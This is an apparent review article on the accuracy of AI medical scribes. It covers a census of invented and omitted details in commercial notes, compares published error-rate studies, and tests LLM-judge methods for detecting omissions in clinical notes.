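| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | Mostly default-filling |
| Working diagnosis missing | 53 | 32 | 22 | Omission |
| "Yesterday" turned into a calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | Default-filling |
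| Telephone history written as an examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | Partly default-filling |
| Planned tests recorded as done | 32 | Not given | 11 | Other hallucination |
| Retracted splint recorded as applied | 11 | 2 | 1 | Other hallucination |

The largest group of errors is labelled "omissions", but it also includes incorrect entries. Some notes left out a patient's answer about allergies. In another consultation, the doctor advised up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but Scribe B recorded "500mg up to four times daily", half the advised maximum. Scribe C replaced ibuprofen, which a patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. It also replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine.

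Those two substitutions look like mishearings, since the names sound alike and Scribe C worked from audio. If so, the drafting model may have copied its transcript accurately. The aspirin allergy that Scribe B entered after an inaudible answer is closer to filling in a default value, although Scribe B also worked from audio and may have transcribed noise as a word.

### Names, sexes and dates that nobody gave

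When the patient's name was inaudible or nobody mentioned the patient's sex, the products sometimes made up the missing detail and used it throughout the note. Scribe C named one patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. It described another, who had said his name was John Smith, as "a 32-year-old woman". Several of Scribe A's notes described the patient as female from the first line, though the consultation hadn't established the patient's sex.

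The Scribe A cases are the clearest examples of default-filling in this group, because that product received only text and could not have misheard anything, but they make up only 10 of the 93 findings. "Gemzar" may have been a speech-recognition program's best guess at an unclear name. The John Smith error is different from both, because the name gave a strong clue that the product either did not use or overrode.

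The invented dates apparently came from counting back from the day on which the researchers replayed the recording. When one patient said that the pain "started yesterday", for example, Scribe C wrote "beginning mid-morning on August 9, 2026". In a live clinic the same calculation would often give the right date, and the reviewing models rated only 2 of the 44 invented-date findings as highly important. A smaller group is harder to excuse, such as a note that turned "last December" into December 2025, which conflicted with the age the patient had given.

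Converting a patient's "about a week ago" to a calendar date can mislead even when the arithmetic is right, because the date hides that the patient was estimating. Recording the patient's words with the date of the visit would keep the same information without the false precision.

### A diagnosis with no place in the note

All 53 findings about missing diagnoses came from Scribe A's notes. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis, so a later reader would not see the reason for the advice.

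The failure occurred with both of Scribe A's templates (30 findings with one and 23 with the other). Fox and colleagues attribute it to the product's note format. They can't inspect how the product works, but their explanation fits the prompt experiments by Tortus and by Verma and colleagues, in which models left out less when the prompt named the kinds of facts to include.

Another group of omissions, with 16 findings from eight consultations, concerned time off work. In one case the doctor told the patient, a nurse, to stay off work until the problem was resolved, and Scribe A left this out of the plan.

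### Examinations, tests and treatment that did not happen

Scribes B and C wrote physical examination findings for consultations in which nobody examined the patient. In one, the doctor said that an examination would normally come next but wasn't possible by telephone. Scribe C's note still had an examination section describing the patient's rash.

This only partly matches the definition of default-filling. As with any missing value, the examination heading should have stayed empty, but the products often filled it with the patient's own account instead of a stock normal finding. The note is then wrong about who observed the rash, which matters because the next clinician will reasonably give more weight to a rash a doctor has examined than to one a patient has described over the phone.

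Fox and colleagues give no rate for this failure because they lacked reliable labels for which consultations were remote, but a rough limit is possible. All 57 PriMock57 consultations used telemedicine software, and the examination findings came from only ten consultations in the census, so at least 47 remote consultations produced no verified finding of this type. A clinician can also make a few genuine observations remotely. In the sample note printed by Papadopoulos Korfiatis and colleagues, the clinician wrote "Looks well, not in pain" as the examination.

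People also write unsupported examination findings into sample notes. The original ACI-BENCH demonstration notes contained details that their creators had added for realism, and Yim and colleagues had four annotators mark them for removal. These included a "well-nourished" patient, a blood pressure of 124/82 and a denial of ear pain, none of which had any basis in the conversation. Scribes could learn to add unsupported details from notes like these, as they could from prefilled records.

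All three products recorded plans as completed actions. In one consultation, the doctor wanted an ECG (a heart tracing) if reception could find a slot, and Scribe C recorded it as performed that day. A colleague who trusts the note might look for a result that doesn't exist, or assume that nobody needs to book the test. In 14 related findings, products recorded options as orders. One doctor discussed a choice between two antibiotics, and Scribe C listed both as prescribed. The researchers graded almost all the findings in both groups as critical. The count is probably low, because the reviewers were more reluctant to uphold this type of error than any other type covered by a search pass.

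In the splint case, the doctor proposed a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, and then corrected himself, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A wrote "Thumb spica applied", and Scribe B made the same kind of mistake, treating an abandoned proposal as the decision. Fox and colleagues found that this error didn't fit any category in published lists of scribe errors, because the doctor did mention the device and the note did not reverse a plain "yes" or "no". The ambulance recordings posed the same difficulty. All 11 findings come from a single consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

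The other types include several that a clinician could easily miss. Scribe B added that a patient's symptoms disturbed sleep, which nobody had discussed. Another patient recalled an HbA1c (a measure of long-term blood sugar) of about 7.7%, and Scribe B entered 7.0%, which suggests better control of the diabetes. Scribe C recorded that a patient's mother had cancer, when it was the grandmother. Another patient had measured a temperature of 37°C at home, and Scribe C entered it among the observed vital signs as 13.7°C, an error that should be easier to catch.

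### How often the products guess

Fox and colleagues conclude from the invented identities that "the products fill unknowns with invented specifics rather than flagging them". The evidence doesn't show that this is a general rule, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not count how often a product flagged an unknown. If it were a general rule, it would be the most important result in the census, because it would mean that the products fill in details whenever information is missing.

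A default-filling rate needs that count. For a field such as the patient's name, across all the notes where the consultation left it open, the rate would be

invented / (invented + flagged + left blank)

The census covered only errors, so it gives only part of the first number. A note that refers to "the patient" throughout, or marks the name as unclear, contains no error and so does not appear in the results.

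The published figures suggest that guessing was far from universal. The identity findings came from 34 consultations, for which the products wrote about 136 notes, or four per consultation. With an estimated 49 distinct errors, at most about 49 of those notes had an invented name or sex, and the other 87 or more had no verified error of this kind. Some of them may have left the detail open, some may have got it right because the patient had stated it, and others may have contained an invention that the reviewers rejected.

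The census shows that each of the three products sometimes guesses, but not that they usually do or that they would guess as often about an allergy as about a name. Allergies would test the claim better than identities, because a connected record system would supply the name but often couldn't show whether the doctor asked about allergies that day.

### What two clinicians accepted

Fox, a physician, checked a sample of the findings with the full note and transcript for each, without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. Fox accepted 20 of 21 verified findings, or 95% (confidence interval 77% to 99%). The exception was an allegedly invented reason and date for stopping a medicine, where the transcript itself was uncertain. A clinician with no other role in the study checked a separate sample and accepted all 12 findings (76% to 100%).

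These results are encouraging, but the clinicians reviewed only 33 of the 618 findings. They also reviewed 13 candidates that the models had rated highly important but then rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine errors. The models may have applied a stricter standard than a clinician would, in which case the true number of faulty notes is higher than the census count. Or the clinicians may have agreed because people tend to agree when someone shows them a suspected error with quotations attached. The checks can't rule this out, because the two clinicians rejected just 1 of 46 items and the researchers included no deliberately false ones.

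In a separate exercise, Fox reviewed ten possible omissions that the models had rejected. Fox agreed with the rejection in eight cases and abstained in two, which is some evidence that Fox wasn't agreeing automatically. But most of the items included only part of the note, and a reader needs the whole note to confirm that a fact is missing.

Outsiders can check the findings only in part. Composo released its prompts, its code and the transcript passages behind each finding, but not the notes, because the products' terms of service restrict republishing them. Anyone with accounts for the products can generate new notes, but the results may differ because the vendors update their software. The census combines notes from June and August 2026 and does not include version numbers.

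### From simulated visits to real ones

The census has no clinician-written notes for comparison, so it can't show whether the scribes did better or worse than a doctor would have. Human-written notes can also be inaccurate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by the same researchers, reports at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in each of the 98 reference notes it examined from PriMock57 and ACI-BENCH. That paper used a different method, so its rate isn't comparable with the census's.

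Real visits are also longer and messier than these consultations and cover more specialties, but reports from live use suggest that the same types of error occur in them. In an outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of staff who answered a survey had noticed at least one hallucination. Their examples included drug allergies, weight, blood pressure and smoking status that nobody had discussed. These are standard fields in a medical record, so the examples fit default-filling better than most of the census's identity errors do. The 47% figure does not measure how many notes contained hallucinations.

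*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines comments from physicians at a large American hospital system, most of them submitted through the scribe's app straight after a visit. Of the 390 safety-related comments, 72 concerned medication errors, the largest group. Physicians also reported wrong names and pronouns, confusion between patients and their caregivers, and invented diagnoses, dates and examination findings. The app had recorded 50,123 visits, but physicians left written comments on only 467 of them, and one physician wrote 151 of those comments. The paper therefore treats the comments as signs that a problem exists and does not estimate how common it is, since a busy doctor may correct an error without reporting it.

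## Why published error rates disagree

Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in three audits from 2024 and 2025, but only 23.1% of the verified findings in the 2026 census by Fox and colleagues. The researchers searched for errors in such different ways that this gap is not evidence that AI scribes now leave out much less or invent much more.

### Three earlier audits

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested two commercial scribes on scripts based on 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher read the patient's lines and a medical resident read the doctor's. The resident then looked for errors in each draft, and two reviewers sorted them by type. Each product wrote 22 notes. Product A made 66 errors and product B made 61, or about three per note. Omissions were 83% of A's errors and 54% of B's. Much of the difference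 came from text that was correct but irrelevant or in the wrong place, which made up 25% of B's errors and 6% of A's.

The oldest of the three audits, *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (Kernberg, Gold and Mohan, 2024), tested ChatGPT-4 with a one-line prompt asking for a SOAP note, rather than a finished product. The model drafted three notes from each of 14 transcripts of simulated visits. Two clinical experts had listed the facts that each note should contain, and raters marked each fact as correct, missing or wrong. The notes averaged 23.6 errors per case, 86.3% of them omissions. The prompt didn't tell the model what to include, so the many omissions are unsurprising.

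For *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms*, Anderson and colleagues played recordings of the same 14 visits to four commercial scribes and a free one, and graded the notes against the same lists of facts. On average, 26.3% of the listed facts were missing or wrong, and omissions made up 76.3% of the errors. The free product's notes had 46.1% of the facts missing or wrong, compared with an average of 21.3% for the four commercial products. Because this audit reused Kernberg and colleagues' visits and lists, the two studies don't provide independent evidence that omissions are the main problem.

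A list of expected facts is a good way to find omissions, because a rater can check whether each item is missing. Invented statements aren't on the list, so the rater has to notice them separately. By contrast, only one of the census's eleven targeted passes looked for missing facts, while the other ten looked for content that was wrong, invented, contradictory or misplaced.

The studies also differ on whether a fact counts as missing if it appears in another part of the note. Suppose the plan says "avoid penicillin because of previous rash" but the allergy section is blank. Fox and colleagues' reviewers would count the allergy as recorded, whereas some other annotation schemes would count it as an omission because it isn't in the required section. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that their reviewers had rejected and found that ten were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere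 in the note. A prescriber who checks only the allergy section would have good reason to prefer the stricter rule.

The studies also measure omissions in different units. The three audits report omissions as a share of errors, so the figure falls if a product makes more errors of other kinds, even if it omits just as much. Fox and colleagues found one earlier study that, like theirs, reports the share of notes with at least one omission. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), 31 physicians assessed 356 notes that a scribe had drafted for them. They found accidental omissions in 18% of the notes, compared with 15.4% in the census. The two figures are probably close partly by chance, because the first depends on physicians noticing what was missing from their own notes and the second on language models reviewing suspected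 errors under a strict instruction.

### The same 1,295 candidates under four standards

Fox and colleagues also measured how much the review standard affects the results. They had Claude Opus 5 review all 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the census notes again, with the same notes, transcripts and settings but a different instruction. In the census, Claude had to reject any candidate it could defensibly refute. In the second review, it had to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

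The researchers had saved each model's separate verdicts from the census, so they could compare four standards on the same candidates.

| Review standard | Candidates upheld | Share of candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 alone, strict | 121 | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 alone, strict | 230 | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
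| Both models, with a third to settle disagreements | 134 | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, lenient toward candidates | 1,023 | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the new instruction, Claude upheld 79.0% of the candidates instead of 9.3%. It changed 902 verdicts, all from rejected to upheld. The choice of model had a smaller effect, but GPT-5.5 flagged twice as many notes as Claude under the same strict instruction. The census procedure, with its second model and tiebreak, gave almost the same totals as Claude alone.

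Neither extreme is the true error rate. Claude had proposed all the candidates, so the 79.0% partly reflects how often it upholds its own proposals when it isn't told to object. The lenient count is also closer to a measure of how much editing a draft needs, while the strict count is closer to a measure of errors that are hard to dispute. For example, the census reviewers upheld only 4.3% of the candidates about text under the wrong heading, while Claude upheld 88.5% of them under the lenient instruction. A careful clinician would move misplaced text, but it is often easy to defend as harmless.

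The experiment shows that changing the instruction alone can raise the number of upheld errors about eight and a half times, but this doesn't explain most of the difference in the share of errors that are omissions. That share stayed between 22.3% and 33.9% under all four standards, well below the 54% to 86% in the earlier audits. Fox and colleagues point out that their reviewers upheld only 6.1% of candidate omissions, against 24.6% of candidate inventions, in the full census. But omissions were only 31.1% of the candidates in the sample, so even a reviewer who accepted every candidate would have reported that share. Most of the remaining gap must come from how the researchers searched for errors, or from differences between the products and visits. Fox and colleagues did not measure the effect of the search, so their claim that the counting method explains the low share goes further than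 their evidence.

Clinicians can't easily settle which standard is right. In a 2026 preprint by Bergman and colleagues, described by Fox and colleagues, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%. Bergman and colleagues work for the vendor whose scribe they tested. In another of their studies, ten clinicians judged whether suspected errors were genuine, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.24 out of 1. By contrast, the two clinicians who checked findings for the census accepted nearly all of them. People seem to miss many errors when they read a note unaided, and which suspected errors they accept depends on who is judging and how researchers ask the question.

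### When an inference counts as supported

Published error rates differ partly because researchers disagree about what a note should contain. *Beyond Literal Summarization*, from the research group at Augnito, which sells clinical documentation software, argues that many supposed hallucinations are ordinary clinical reasoning. The researchers had a language model write SOAP notes from 100 transcripts and used an LLM judge to check the notes under two rules.

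Under the literal rule, the judge marked a statement as hallucinated if nobody had directly said it in the visit. Under the second rule, it also accepted paraphrases, equivalent drug names, standard summary phrases and any inference a trained clinician would reasonably draw. The average hallucination rate was 35.2% under the literal rule and 9.1% under the second. Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%.

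The case for the second rule is strong. In the published sample visit, a man describes three weeks of burning stomach pain after meals and at night. He takes ibuprofen almost every day, and his father had ulcers. The doctor stops the ibuprofen, starts a drug to protect the stomach and orders a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The doctor never says "peptic ulcer disease", but a colleague reading the note later needs that suspected diagnosis to see the reason for the treatment and the test. A literal judge would penalise the model for including it. Developers who trained or prompted their model to satisfy the judge could end up with notes that only repeat what people said. Clinicians would also learn to ignore warnings from a checker that flags "lisinopril" because the patient used the brand name Zestril.

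The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% exaggerates how much depends on inference. Of the 15 example statements in the paper, ten changed from hallucinated to supported, but five of those are translations or synonyms that few people would call errors, such as "emesis" for vomiting. The second judge could also use a medical knowledge base and looked for support in every section of the note, so the researchers changed several things at once. Its average was close to the human one, which is encouraging, but the two could still have flagged different statements.

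Normal findings are the hardest examples. The sample note opens its Objective section with "Alert, in no acute distress", though neither the doctor nor the patient says anything like it. The literal rule counts the line as a hallucination. Under the second rule, the judge finds no mention or paraphrase anywhere in the visit, then checks whether the line is a reasonable inference or a standard summary. It accepts the line because its prompt gives "in no acute distress" as an example of an acceptable summary if the patient's vital signs are normal. The paper explains that such a phrase is standard for a walking patient "with normal vitals".

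The transcript contains no vital signs. The doctor presses on the patient's abdomen and listens to his bowels, but nobody mentions his pulse, temperature or blood pressure, even though he takes medicine for high blood pressure. The judge therefore accepted one normal finding on the basis of another when both were missing from the transcript and appear to be default values.

The line may well be accurate. The man's clear answers are reasonable evidence that he is alert. Only the doctor could see whether he looked distressed, and the man had described his pain as "pretty bad". Anderson and colleagues found a much more dangerous use of the same stock word. In a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, the doctor said that the patient was lethargic, but the free scribe recorded the patient as alert. Under the second rule, that would count as an error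 because the note contradicts what the doctor said. If the doctor had noticed the lethargy without mentioning it, the judge could have accepted "alert" as a standard summary.

The sample note has other details that look like routine clinical wording but go beyond the transcript. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records "a 15 pack-year history". A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, so this figure is correct only if he smoked a pack a day. At two packs a day, it would be 30. Doctors use this number when deciding whom to screen for lung cancer. The note also gives his age as 54, which nobody states in the transcript. It may have come from his medical record, but the paper doesn't say so.

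A better rule would treat paraphrases, inferred diagnoses and examination findings differently. A checker can safely accept synonyms and paraphrases. It can accept an inferred diagnosis if the note labels it as suspected. The paper's own definitions do this ("Likely PUD", for peptic ulcer disease), but the sample note does not. Examination findings and measurements should need a source in the visit or the patient's record, because a reader will assume that a clinician observed them. Under that rule, the sample note would open its Objective section with "General appearance: [NOT MENTIONED]", and the doctor could fill in the finding before signing.

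### Comparisons with notes written by people

An error rate for AI notes is easier to interpret beside a rate for human notes checked in the same way. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) compares notes from an AI scribe sold by Suki, where the study took place, with notes that physicians wrote from the same recordings of 97 real visits in five specialties. Two reviewers from the relevant specialty rated each pair of notes without knowing which one came from the software.

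The reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. The difference is probably not due to chance (p = 0.01), but both figures come from a single yes-or-no question about whether any inaccuracies were due to hallucinated content. A harmless extra word would count the same as an invented allergy. The physicians had not been at the visits, so the hallucinations reported in their notes can't be facts they remembered that weren't recorded. They may be inferences like those in the Augnito note, real mistakes, or both. Palm and colleagues don't break the hallucinations down by type.

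The figure for human-written notes also depends on very few physicians, because only one wrote the notes for each specialty. In obstetrics and gynaecology, both reviewers strongly preferred the physician's notes, while in general medicine, orthopaedics and cardiology, all the reviewers preferred the AI notes. Overall, reviewers preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's 39%, even though they reported more hallucinations in the AI notes. They rated the AI notes as more thorough and better organised, but less concise.

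Palm and colleagues reported high agreement between reviewers on hallucinations. However, their statistic assumes that random answers would split evenly between yes and no, so it overstates agreement when most answers are no. Suki itself later became much more critical of the method. Its *One score, nine dimensions, zero signal* describes using the same rating scale on 84 paired notes and reports that "No one could agree on what counts as a 'hallucination'". The 31% and 20% figures are therefore better evidence of a difference between the two groups of notes than of the actual rate in either group.

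AI scribes did worse in a larger comparison. Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration had eleven AI scribes and eighteen clinicians write notes from audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was for a patient with acute low back pain. Federal Practitioner reports that the clinicians averaged 43.8 out of 50 on that case and the scribes averaged 20.3. The gaps were wider in the recordings with background noise or a speaker wearing a mask.

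These scores measure overall quality, so they can't be converted into error rates. A note can lose points for poor organisation without containing a false statement. The clinicians also weren't working under normal clinic conditions, where a doctor may have to finish one note while the next patient waits.

That difference may matter a great deal, because a small outpatient trial with real notes found the opposite. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 AI notes and the notes clinicians had written for the same appointments. The AI notes averaged 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI notes did better mainly on thoroughness and organisation, and scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 out of 5, against 4.83). Eighteen pairs are too few to outweigh the larger study, but the trial compared the software with the notes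 it would replace. Neither study tested AI drafts that a clinician had corrected before they entered the record.

### Which figures a buyer can compare

Similar percentages can measure different things. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 31.3% of notes, a figure that includes omissions and comes from a procedure that rejected about nine in ten suspected errors. Palm and colleagues reported hallucinations in 31%, based on one question put to human reviewers, and did not count omissions in that figure. A buyer cannot compare either figure with the 26.3% of listed facts that Anderson and colleagues found missing or wrong, or with the much lower rates per sentence that Asgari and colleagues published for Tortus.

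Vendors' figures need the same care. NHS England tells organisations to obtain a supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but Fox and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how to measure them. One vendor they cite reported capturing 90.2% of the relevant facts, but counted a missing fact as a defect only if it was major or critical. A useful answer from a supplier would cover how it defines an error, what unit the rate uses, how reviewers searched for missing facts, and whether unsupported normal findings count as hallucinations.

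Differences within one study are more informative, provided that the products received the same visits in the same form and the same reviewers checked the notes. For example, Anderson and colleagues' results are good evidence that the free product was less accurate than the other four on those 14 visits. Biro and colleagues' results suggest that clinicians using product A should look mainly for missing facts, while those using product B should also expect irrelevant or misplaced text.

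Small differences between products may still mean little. In Fox and colleagues' sample of 115 notes, an estimated 27.8% were faulty, with a confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A test of that size can't reliably separate two products ten percentage points apart. The ranking can also depend on how strictly reviewers judge errors. Under the strict census review, the share of suspected errors that reviewers upheld was about four and a half times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was only 1.2 times as high, and Scribes B and C swapped places in the ranking.

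A clinic choosing between products could therefore run them on the same sample of its own visits and count the errors under a strict and a lenient standard. The model calls for the whole census cost about $530, although recording the notes takes much longer and using real patient data would require privacy approval. If the two standards rank the products differently, the clinic should treat them as tied on accuracy.

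## Automated checks for missing facts

A developer can have an LLM judge check each draft before the clinician signs it. The judge can check for invented statements by comparing each entry with the transcript. If a note records an aspirin allergy, for example, the judge can search the transcript for aspirin and reject the entry if nobody mentioned it. Omissions are harder to catch because the note has no entry to check. To catch a missing allergy, the judge has to work out from the transcript that the patient reported a reaction, decide that it belongs in the note, and then search the whole note for it under any wording.

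### Looking up what a note says

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) checks summaries of hospital stays. It splits a summary into short statements and retrieves the most relevant facts from the patient's record for each one. A language model then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed. A default value would usually get the label "not addressed", because the record has nothing on the subject.

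Chung and colleagues tested the checker on 13,290 statements about 100 patients, taken from summaries by hospital doctors and by a language model. Three clinicians labelled each statement, and their labels were combined into a single answer. The checker matched that answer for up to 92.7% of statements, while the clinicians agreed with each other on at most 88.5%. The researchers take this as a sign that the checker outperforms the average clinician. The comparison slightly favours the checker, because a combined label is less erratic than one person's. Most statements were also easy to label. A checker is meant to find unsupported statements, and where at least one clinician chose "not supported", agreement among the three fell to about a third.

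Testing whether each statement in a summary is supported doesn't detect omissions. In a published example, a checker found support for 27 of the 30 statements in a summary. Deleting half of those 27 would leave the rest just as well supported.

### Notes with one known omission

Fox and colleagues, who ran the census of commercial scribes, tested whether judges can find omissions in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They needed notes in which they knew exactly what was missing. The clinician-written notes in public datasets were no use as an answer key, because they differed from their own transcripts in an average of 10.7 material ways per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-BENCH. The researchers therefore started from the transcripts:

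1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and other models checked the list.
2. A model repaired the clinician's note so that it contained the important facts on the list.
3. The researchers removed one fact from the repaired note, and other models checked that the removal had worked.

In the first step, the model recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the original lists for consultations that the researchers had written themselves. The third step was harder because facts are often repeated in clinical notes. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44% of the newest attempts to completely remove a fact failed the check.

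The main test had 293 notes with an omission. Of these, 150 lacked the fact completely, 86 contained a fragment of it, and 57 still stated it in full elsewhere. Another 202 notes had an added or altered statement. The researchers also kept the 112 complete notes they had used to make the faulty ones.

### What the judges caught

The researchers' main judge was GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, chosen to match the cost and speed limits of a working product. They tried eight designs, varying whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing facts, whether it gave a yes-or-no answer or a score out of 10, and whether they asked it once or eight times.

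The first measure of the judge's performance is the probability that it rates a faulty note below the complete version of that note, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is chance. A clinic could not use this measure because it never has the complete version. The second measure is how often the judge flags a faulty note when shown only that note, which is informative only alongside the share of complete notes it flags by mistake.

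| Judge | Ranking, added or altered statements | Ranking, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
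| Support and completeness, score, asked once, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.961 | 0.683 | 19.9% | 2.1% |

All eight GPT-5.4 judge designs were far better at finding added or altered statements than omissions. Telling the judge to look for missing facts made it flag more notes, including more that had nothing missing. The judge in the second row would interrupt the clinician over nearly a third of the complete notes.

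Rewording the prompt helped only slightly. The prompt for Composo's production judge included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised it to 25.6%, but all three versions flagged 12.1% of complete notes. The researchers also used an optimiser, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the better-scoring versions. In the most carefully controlled run, its best prompt for checking facts gained 5.2 points in ranking omissions on the 20 consultations used to select it, but lost 2.3 points on 47 new ones.

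The last row of the table limits how far these results generalise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, with almost the same simple prompt budget and no list of facts, flagged a fifth of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the complete ones. Flagging every note that scored below 10 raised these rates to 44.9% and 9.6%. Gemini doesn't allow users to switch reasoning off entirely, so the improvement may come from the model or from the extra reasoning. A single general question was useless for catching omissions only with GPT-5.4 without reasoning, but omissions were harder to catch than inventions for both models.

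### Asking about one fact at a time

To find omissions, the researchers take each fact in the source and look for it in the note. Chung and colleagues' checker works in the opposite direction, from the note to the source.

1. **List.** A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. **Audit.** A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
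3. **Check.** A third model reads the note and the list and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, which might influence how hard it looks.
4. **Second look.** For each fact marked absent, a model searches the note again and must quote the passage if it finds one.
5. **Decide.** The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In a hypothetical example, the patient with the infected cut says that penicillin gave her a rash, and the doctor prescribes clarithromycin. Both drafts below leave the allergy section blank. Draft A doesn't mention the rash, while the plan in draft B includes "clarithromycin, as penicillin caused a rash".

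| Fact from the transcript | Grade | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penicillin caused a rash | Critical | Absent | Present |
| Clarithromycin 500 mg twice daily for seven days | Critical | Present | Present |
| Return if the redness spreads | Critical | Present | Present |
| The cut happened while gardening | Peripheral | Absent | Absent |
| Decision | | Flag | No flag |

The system correctly flags the missing allergy in draft A and ignores the gardening. It passes draft B because the plan mentions the rash.

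This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the 293 test notes with an omission and 3 of the 112 complete notes (2.7%). It flagged 39.7% of the notes that were missing a critical fact. It was poor at detecting added or altered statements, with a ranking score of 0.661, because a note can contain every listed fact and still include invented ones. A product that used it would also need a checker that compares each statement in the note with the transcript.

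The second look was unnecessary. In a test on 47 consultations, it overturned 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts but did not measurably change which notes the system caught.

The researchers detected more omissions with a single call. They used one of the optimiser's early prompts, which told the judge to make a mental inventory of the important facts and then check the note for each. With reasoning off, the judge flagged 23.0% of notes with omissions and 21.9% of complete ones. With a large reasoning allowance, it flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. The large-allowance version cost $0.046 per note, about a tenth of the pipeline's $0.45. It is unclear how much the inventory instruction contributed, because the plain prompt ranked omissions equally well with the same allowance (0.670 against 0.669), and the researchers didn't test whether it could also produce a usable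 flag.

The result may also be partly circular, because the pipeline lists facts in much the same way as the researchers did when they built the test, using the same model. However, a cruder fact-by-fact checker that used different prompts, and a different model to list the facts, ranked omissions about as well, so the shared method and model can't explain the whole gain. Fox, a physician who had designed the study, also read ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight designs disagreed, and agreed with the pipeline every time, without knowing which result came from which system.

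### The list, the verdicts and the decision

The remedy gives the judge a list of facts and asks for a separate verdict on each. To separate the effects of these two changes, the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list but asked for a single score. These results come from 131 notes with omissions that the researchers had withheld from the optimiser.

| What the judge received and returned | Ranking, omissions |
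|---|---|
| No list, one score | 0.570 |
| Fact list, one score | 0.634 |
| Fact list, one score, large reasoning allowance | 0.699 |
| Fact list, a verdict on each fact | 0.786 |

The list accounts for 0.064 of the total gain of 0.216, or about 30%, and the separate verdicts account for the rest. This split is approximate because the second row is a single run, and repeated runs of the first design ranged from 0.508 to 0.603. The separate verdicts contributed more because the judge, even when given the list, used only four different scores across 198 notes, so the scores lost most of its findings about individual facts.

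Averaging the verdicts loses information in a similar way. When one fact in 38 is missing, the share of facts present falls by only 2.6 percentage points. Complete notes averaged 95.3% and notes with an omission 92.9%. With a cut-off that flagged 2.1% of complete notes, the average caught 7.6% of the omissions. The rule about critical facts caught 20.6% from the same verdicts with the same false-alarm rate. The researchers devised the rule after seeing these results, which could have inflated its catch rate, but it did slightly better (27.8%) on the 162 omissions they hadn't used.

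Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, had already used a list of facts to measure omissions, though for comparing models and not for deciding which notes to flag. Their system lists the facts in a conversation, finds those missing from the Subjective section and adds up a penalty for each:

total = sum of max(i, u) over all omitted facts

Here i is the fact's importance (1 for critical, 0.5 for important, 0.1 for other) and u measures how much a possible diagnosis depends on that fact alone. The system groups facts that point to the same underlying process, and each fact in a group of n gets u = 1/n. If fever, headache and chills all suggest inflammation, the penalty for omitting one of them is at least a third of a point. The penalty for omitting the only clue to a rare diagnosis is a full point, even if the diagnosis is unlikely.

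In one example, a patient with heart failure complains of fatigue. The draft left out her low hemoglobin, which scored 1, and her trip to Vermont, which scored 0.1. It also left out that she had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat. The system scored this omission 0.1 too, which looks too low because both symptoms are typical signs of worsening heart failure.

Three doctors checked 330 of the system's decisions. They agreed with it 80.0% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on how important the fact was. The second figure is probably inflated because the doctors saw the system's importance grade before giving their own. They had no suggested answer when judging whether a fact was missing.

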